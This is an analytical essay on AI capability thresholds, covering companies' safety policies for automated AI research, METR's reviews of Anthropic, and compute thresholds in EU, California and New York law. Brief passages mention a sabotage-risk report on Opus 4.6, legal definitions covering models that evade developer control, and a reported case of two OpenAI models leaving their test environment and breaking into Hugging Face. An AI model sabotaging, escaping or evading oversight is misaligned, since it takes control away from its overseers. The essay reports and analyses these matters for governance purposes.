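OpenAI's April 2026 principles neither repeat nor withdraw the promise. Altman wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This commitment is weaker because OpenAI would work with others temporarily, would decide for itself when that was necessary, and would not have to stop competing. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and noted another change, which was that Altman now wanted society to contend with "each successive level of AI capability".

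Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't mention the missing Charter promise. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, so that promise formally stands, though it is hard to believe anyone at OpenAI still plans around it.

### From AGI to automated research

The large AI companies also have safety policies, which mostly avoid the word AGI. Instead, they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company is supposed to add safeguards. The threshold closest to AGI concerns AI that can do the work of AI researchers. Such a system could help build a better successor, which could build a better one still, perhaps faster than anyone could test them.

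The three leading companies describe this point differently.

| Policy | AI replaces researchers | AI speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Capabilities advance twice as fast, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical" level) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
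| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model could automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

The same event could therefore cross one company's threshold and fall far short of another's. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic would probably be over its threshold, but OpenAI would be well below its "Critical" threshold, which requires a fivefold speed-up.

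OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a lower level, "High". A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI introduced this wording in April 2025. Its 2023 framework used a broader category, model autonomy, which combined the ability to do AI research with the ability to escape the company's control.

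Anthropic's version is the most detailed. The current wording is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. The replacement test allows a model to cost up to about five times as much as the staff it could replace. For the acceleration test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

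Doubling the speed of AI progress requires squaring a year's gain, not just doubling it, because improvements multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, making training nine times as effective. A year at double speed would make it 81 times as effective.

Doubling researchers' productivity does not double progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, explains why with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Computing power keeps growing at its old rate, so in Anthropic's example algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up nine times (three squared).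 If AI only doubled each researcher's productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by about a fifth.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust must approve the assessment only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

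### Acting on doubt: May 2025

In the best-known decision under one of these policies, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a stronger set of safeguards called ASL-3. The threshold for these safeguards was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

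The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, let a model keep the weaker safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt was enough to require stronger ones. OpenAI took similar precautions two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

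There is a good case for taking precautions before a model is proven dangerous. A doctor who suspects meningitis starts antibiotics before the laboratory confirms it, because unnecessary treatment does far less harm than a day's delay. If a company waits for proof that its model can help make a weapon, the first proof may be an attack. Anthropic's caution also had a drawback, since the filters that block dangerous questions about biology also block some harmless ones.

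The less generous reading is that "cannot rule out" lets a company avoid ever announcing what its model can do. The public learns that the company is unsure and has taken precautions, and the model goes on sale. The company also decides when it can no longer rule out a capability, because nobody outside can calculate from test scores whether a model is "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

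Anthropic had also just made the safeguards easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it changed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the few employees able to steal one didn't change the risk much. The argument is reasonable, but making it so close to the release made it less persuasive.

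Later events favour the generous reading, at least for weapons. By September 2026 Anthropic had made a positive finding. It judged that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The finding appears in the model's safety document, *System Card* (2026). By then, the safeguards had been in place for more than a year. A company that used the phrase only to avoid a positive finding would be unlikely to make one later.

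### Doubt about AI research

Anthropic treated doubt about AI research capabilities differently. From March 2025, its policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

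Anthropic then published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its own developers' work. Such a report was much of what crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required, so Anthropic took a main precaution without determining that the model had crossed it. This can again be read as prudence, but it also meant that Anthropic's safety team did not make the world's first announcement of an automated junior AI researcher.

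The subjective judgments came partly from surveys of Anthropic's own staff. For the Opus 4.6 system card, the company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools. All 16, who were judging their own employer's product, said no. Even if they were a random sample of the research staff, that result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 17% of the staff thinking it could.

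METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in the February 2026 edition of that report, which regularly assesses the dangers from all of Anthropic's models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed, on the published evidence alone, that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. METR updated its review after Anthropic proposed corrections, but still judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

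### How Anthropic rewrote the threshold

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced its whole policy. The new policy no longer defined the threshold by comparison with an entry-level researcher. The main dates in the threshold's history are below.

| Date | Change to the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
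| March 2025 | It splits this in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | The rewritten policy describes acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| April 2026 | Anthropic specifies that it means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes no longer counts |

The rewrite also changed what a threshold commits Anthropic to do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful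 company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has crossed the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. Neither situation seems likely while several companies are within months of each other and reveal little about their safeguards. The most certain consequence of crossing the threshold is now an outside review, which Anthropic must obtain if the public version of its Risk Report leaves out important information.

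The new policy also shifts the burden of proof. The old policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from the threshold, so doubt counted in favour of safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that it is, so doubt alone changes nothing. A model with a 40% chance of being past the threshold would have triggered the old rule but wouldn't trigger the new one. The word "plausible" still appears, but it applies only to the cause of a doubling that Anthropic has already accepted it observed or expects.

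### The decisions of autumn 2026

This difference mattered within months. When Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) appeared, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research but didn't yet believe that it had doubled the pace.

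METR, which had access to a private version of the report, reviewed that judgment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Under the 2025 rule, a plausible crossing would have been enough to require stronger safeguards.

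In September, Anthropic again assessed the risk as low for Mythos 5.1. It judged the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and its effect on the pace of research in line with existing trends. METR had access to the model for ten working days. Most of the evidence METR relied on came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR also ran a few tests of its own, including one in which the model had to do open-ended research and write it up, and a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

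Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. METR (2026) considered it a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. This assessment is relevant to the replacement test, but it doesn't show whether AI was already accelerating research enough to meet the other test.

METR had spent eleven weeks on that second question, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) four days before the launch. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR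 analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed". According to Cotra, Anthropic had warned only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in its filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". He wrote that such assessments remain "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them ended in good decisions.

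The disagreement depends largely on what "double" is measured against. If progress runs at 2.0 times its old pace and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would run at about 1.2 times the old pace. Anthropic's progress would be twice as fast as in the past, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (2.0 ÷ 1.2). Cotra relies on the comparison with the past, but version 3.4 appears to require doubling by both comparisons. If AI's share stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to double by the stricter comparison.

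So METR's figures gave Anthropic a defensible reason not to declare the threshold met. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A company that tells investors it may imminently cross the threshold must think the required pace is close. METR's figures are also very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which extends from clearly below a doubling to clearly above it.

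Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is real, but the redactions leave Anthropic in control of most of the public evidence about its own threshold.

Staff estimates of productivity gains don't help much either. Anthropic had earlier estimated that a Mythos model made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this figure literally to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, meetings included. Its author thought this very unlikely. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelve times. That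 is close to the tenfold gain she estimates a sustained doubling of progress would need, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

Better tests may not arrive in time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. To rule out a threshold, a company needs tests that its best model still fails, and such tests are becoming scarce.

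### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". That goal sounds similar to Anthropic's old threshold of a model that could fully automate entry-level research, which Anthropic had stopped using seven months earlier.

OpenAI's system could deserve to be called an intern without being able to replace an entry-level employee, because an intern can be useful while somebody else chooses the projects and checks the results. It could also fall short of OpenAI's own "High" level, which refers to a mid-career engineer. The announcement was about a research goal, which a company can define generously because reaching it carries no obligations. Crossing a safety threshold may require extra safeguards or an outside review, and companies have been much slower to say they have crossed one.

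### Whether the thresholds are moving

Critics accuse companies of moving their thresholds as their models approach them. The timing of Anthropic's changes gives this some support. The company admitted that AI R&D-4 was hard to rule out and dropped it two weeks later. The July revision took effect one week before the date of the models that METR thought might have crossed the line. In October 2024, Anthropic had also turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and adapt without human help into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require those safeguards. In August 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that more detailed definitions had replaced simple ones.

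The April 2026 change probably mattered most. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could have taken the February wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Its own figure of four times would already have exceeded that threshold. The meaning it chose might require researchers to become around nine times as productive.

Anthropic replied that the new wording clarified the original meaning and didn't significantly alter the policy, although the policy's changelog also mentions "some substantive changes". In July it argued more convincingly that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each advance speeds up the next. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress continues at its usual pace rather than accelerating. Anthropic also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

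Anthropic has always called its Responsible Scaling Policy a living document, and it publishes each version with a list of changes. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

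These replies are partly fair. Nobody in 2023 could have written a good test for 2026, and keeping a bad one for consistency would protect nobody. But the revisions to Anthropic's research threshold since early 2026 have mostly made it harder to cross, and Anthropic wrote all of them while its models were getting close to it. Anthropic could have addressed much of the criticism by keeping the old threshold alongside the new one and reporting against both. Its current policy states that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds", a description that fits the threshold Anthropic removed in February.

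## Computing-power and capability thresholds in EU, California and New York law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws for the most advanced AI models, but none of the laws uses the term AGI. They rely mainly on training compute, placing extra duties on a developer if training its model took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. This test doesn't require regulators to decide whether the model outperforms humans.

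The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government about models above that threshold and share their safety test results. The threshold was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had replaced the thresholds. California put the 10^26 threshold into law eight months later.

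The laws describe generality only loosely. The EU's AI Act describes a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. Neither description compares the model with a human worker, and ordinary chatbots have met both for years.

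### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

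6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama's training compute was almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations but 38% of the American threshold. The model passed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training. To reach the American threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

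| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Invented example | 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so the calculation uses the smaller number.

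The rule is approximate, but an error of 20% matters only for a model close to a threshold, and Llama is far from both. A bigger problem is that many leading developers no longer publish their parameter and token counts. Outsiders then have to estimate compute from how many chips a company used and for how long, while the company has exact records.

### How the EU procedure works

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

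The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This compares models with each other rather than with people, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A model that easily meets it in 2025 could fall far short in 2027. Article 51 calls for an evaluation using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", which a company's lawyers could dispute almost as easily as a definition of AGI.

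The Act avoids most of that argument by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. The Commission cited an estimate that training a model with that much computation cost tens of millions of euros.

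Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider, the Act's word for the company responsible for the model, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training takes a lot of planning, and companies allocate computing power in advance. A company that reserves enough chips in January for a run of Llama's size knows then that the model will pass the threshold, so its two weeks start in January even if training won't finish until summer.

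The provider can argue in its notification that the model should "exceptionally" be exempt from the classification because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission must reject arguments that aren't "sufficiently substantiated".

Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure* gives the full definition of systemic risk, which determines what the provider has to disprove. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread widely through products built on the model. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because the model either has a wide reach or could foreseeably harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

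If a company trains a model inefficiently, using 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the model scores far below the leaders on every serious benchmark, the company has a good argument that the model poses no systemic risk. Systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model that lacks them can't pose it. A company whose model matches the leaders but has few customers has a weaker argument, because foreseeable harm can meet the definition even without wide reach.

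The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute and the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A company that built something close to AGI with very little computing power could therefore still come under the strictest rules, but only after the Commission designated the model.

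A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, as companies can with other Commission decisions addressed to them.

### The scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 and published their names. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members serve two-year terms, publish declarations of interests and must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers. They can issue an alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51.

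An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members take part, and must state the relevant facts and the reasons for it. A third of the members, or 20, can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, may refuse.

OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed none of this about their own panel. That panel would have had the power to decide the question, whereas the EU's panel can only raise it with the Commission. Even if 50 of the EU panel's 60 scientists thought a small model was as capable as the best in the world, the Commission could still decline to designate it.

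### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

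According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. By early December, there were no public reports of a designation, a successful rebuttal or an alert from the panel. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not seem to have published one.

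When a company passes the threshold, notifies the Commission and accepts the classification, there is no public record of it until the Commission publishes the list. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether the procedure is working smoothly or providers are failing to notify.

The Commission also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post". If the Commission learns of a break-in this way, it could easily miss a small model with surprising abilities.

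Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change this procedure. The official text of 27 July shows no amendment to Article 51 or Article 52, and the threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations. The changes mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category based on a system's use, such as screening job applicants. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

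### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

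Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how advanced its models are. A start-up with $10 billion from investors and no revenue could train the most capable model without counting as large. It would have to publish a short report with each model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. The law's civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

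SB 53 describes dangerous capabilities in its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
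- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and it doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage.

A system that did most paid work well and stayed under control could meet the Charter definition of AGI without posing any of these risks, while a much narrower system could pose a catastrophic risk by being very good at biology. It is therefore sensible for a safety law to focus on these risks rather than on AGI. But SB 53 covers models based on the computing power used to train them, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model, however dangerous it is.

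### The duty to follow a published framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it responds when a model reaches one, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. If the company breaks its own framework, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, roughly what OpenAI took in every 26 minutes at the end of 2025.

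The duty still changes the status of companies' voluntary policies. When a company makes a promise in its California framework, someone outside the company can decide whether it kept that promise, which is not the case for a promise in a blog post. The law also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

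The company still controls the wording of its framework, however, and can change it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose model was approaching a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and explain why. A company can also leave its most demanding promises out of the framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

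An Attorney General would also find some promises hard to enforce. Suppose a framework requires extra security "if we determine" that a model can automate AI research, and the company never makes that determination. To win, the state would have to show that the company hadn't done the assessment it promised, or had misled the public about the result. Showing that the model probably had the capability might not be enough.

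### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The original banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to pay for an annual independent audit. The amendments removed both requirements and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

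The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, also changed the trigger. The original bill, as published by the Senate, defined a frontier model as one that needed more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power, or one "distilled" from such a model, meaning trained to imitate it. *S. 8828* replaced these tests with California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue test and the meaning of catastrophic risk.

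The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will be stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, though both laws require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large frontier developers will also have to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. The list won't name models, but it should show which companies accept that they meet the threshold.

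| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Above the line | Systemic risk, unless the provider rebuts it | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Below the line | Commission can designate | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties |
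| Largest main penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| December 2026 | In force and enforceable | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### Whether federal law will override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 provides that it won't apply where this happens. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute did this. The main attempts at pre-emption had come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

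In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. The group is right about the order, because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force could still persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

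A legal challenge can have an effect without succeeding in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

Congress has considered several ways to pre-empt state AI laws. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models.

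The FRONTIER Act, now the leading House bill, would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas include most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed a softer version that would set a federal minimum and preserve more protective state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, it would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. It would be harder to decide whether a state law with a shorter deadline but a smaller fine was more protective than the federal law.

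Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so the softer version is more likely there. Until Congress or a court acts, SB 53 will stay in force and New York's law will take effect on schedule.

### The case against compute as a proxy

Training compute became a legal test because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, called compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection that September when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. He warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that a law aimed at the largest ones might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB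 53, which has the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

A fixed computing-power threshold becomes weaker each year as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. An equally capable model would fall below the American threshold within a year and below the EU's within three.

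A model's training compute does not always reflect its capability. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold, and the further training for R1 added comparatively little. Later that year the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model.

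Distillation creates a different gap, because a developer can train a very large model and then teach a small one to imitate its answers, which takes far less computing power. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines partly close this gap by also counting the original model's compute. California and New York count the developer's modifications to an earlier model, but a small model that learned from a large one's answers is arguably a new model rather than a modified one.

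Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, distils it into one that took 10^25 and sells only the small one. The company is still a frontier developer because of the large model, and if it has enough revenue, its safety framework must cover how it uses that model internally. The small model might need no report. A competitor that built its own copy by collecting the large model's answers over the internet might not be a frontier developer. New York legislators wrote their original law to cover distilled models, but dropped that coverage to match California.

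Companies now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. California and New York explicitly count this later compute, and the EU counts "cumulative" training compute, so the objection that thresholds miss it is weaker than it used to be.

None of the laws counts the computing power a model uses when it runs. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations may solve far harder problems if its owner runs it for ten hours instead of one minute, or runs a thousand copies together, but its training compute doesn't change, so it stays below the California and New York threshold.

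### The reply that compute is only a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute should be an initial filter for models that deserve closer examination, and shouldn't by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows it in advance. A developer also can't easily reduce it to avoid scrutiny, whereas a model can do badly on a capability test because testers didn't give it the right tools or enough time.

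A computing-power threshold works like an airport metal detector, which goes off for belt buckles and misses plastic explosives but lets staff search a few passengers instead of all of them. The detector is a good defence as long as staff search the people who set it off and can also stop a suspicious person who doesn't.

As written, the EU procedure meets both conditions. A provider above the threshold can show that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. California and New York have neither option. Whether a model is covered there depends entirely on the 10^26 threshold, so the argument that compute is only a filter doesn't really defend it. A better defence is that crossing the threshold brings only light obligations. A large developer has to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents, and the serious companies had already written such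 frameworks voluntarily. That defence would fail if legislators later used the same threshold to trigger a ban on release or a compulsory pause.

The threshold also becomes less selective as training runs grow. The Commission wrote in 2024 of a handful of companies, but by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models it believed were above 10^25. Far fewer had passed 10^26. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was among the first to do so.

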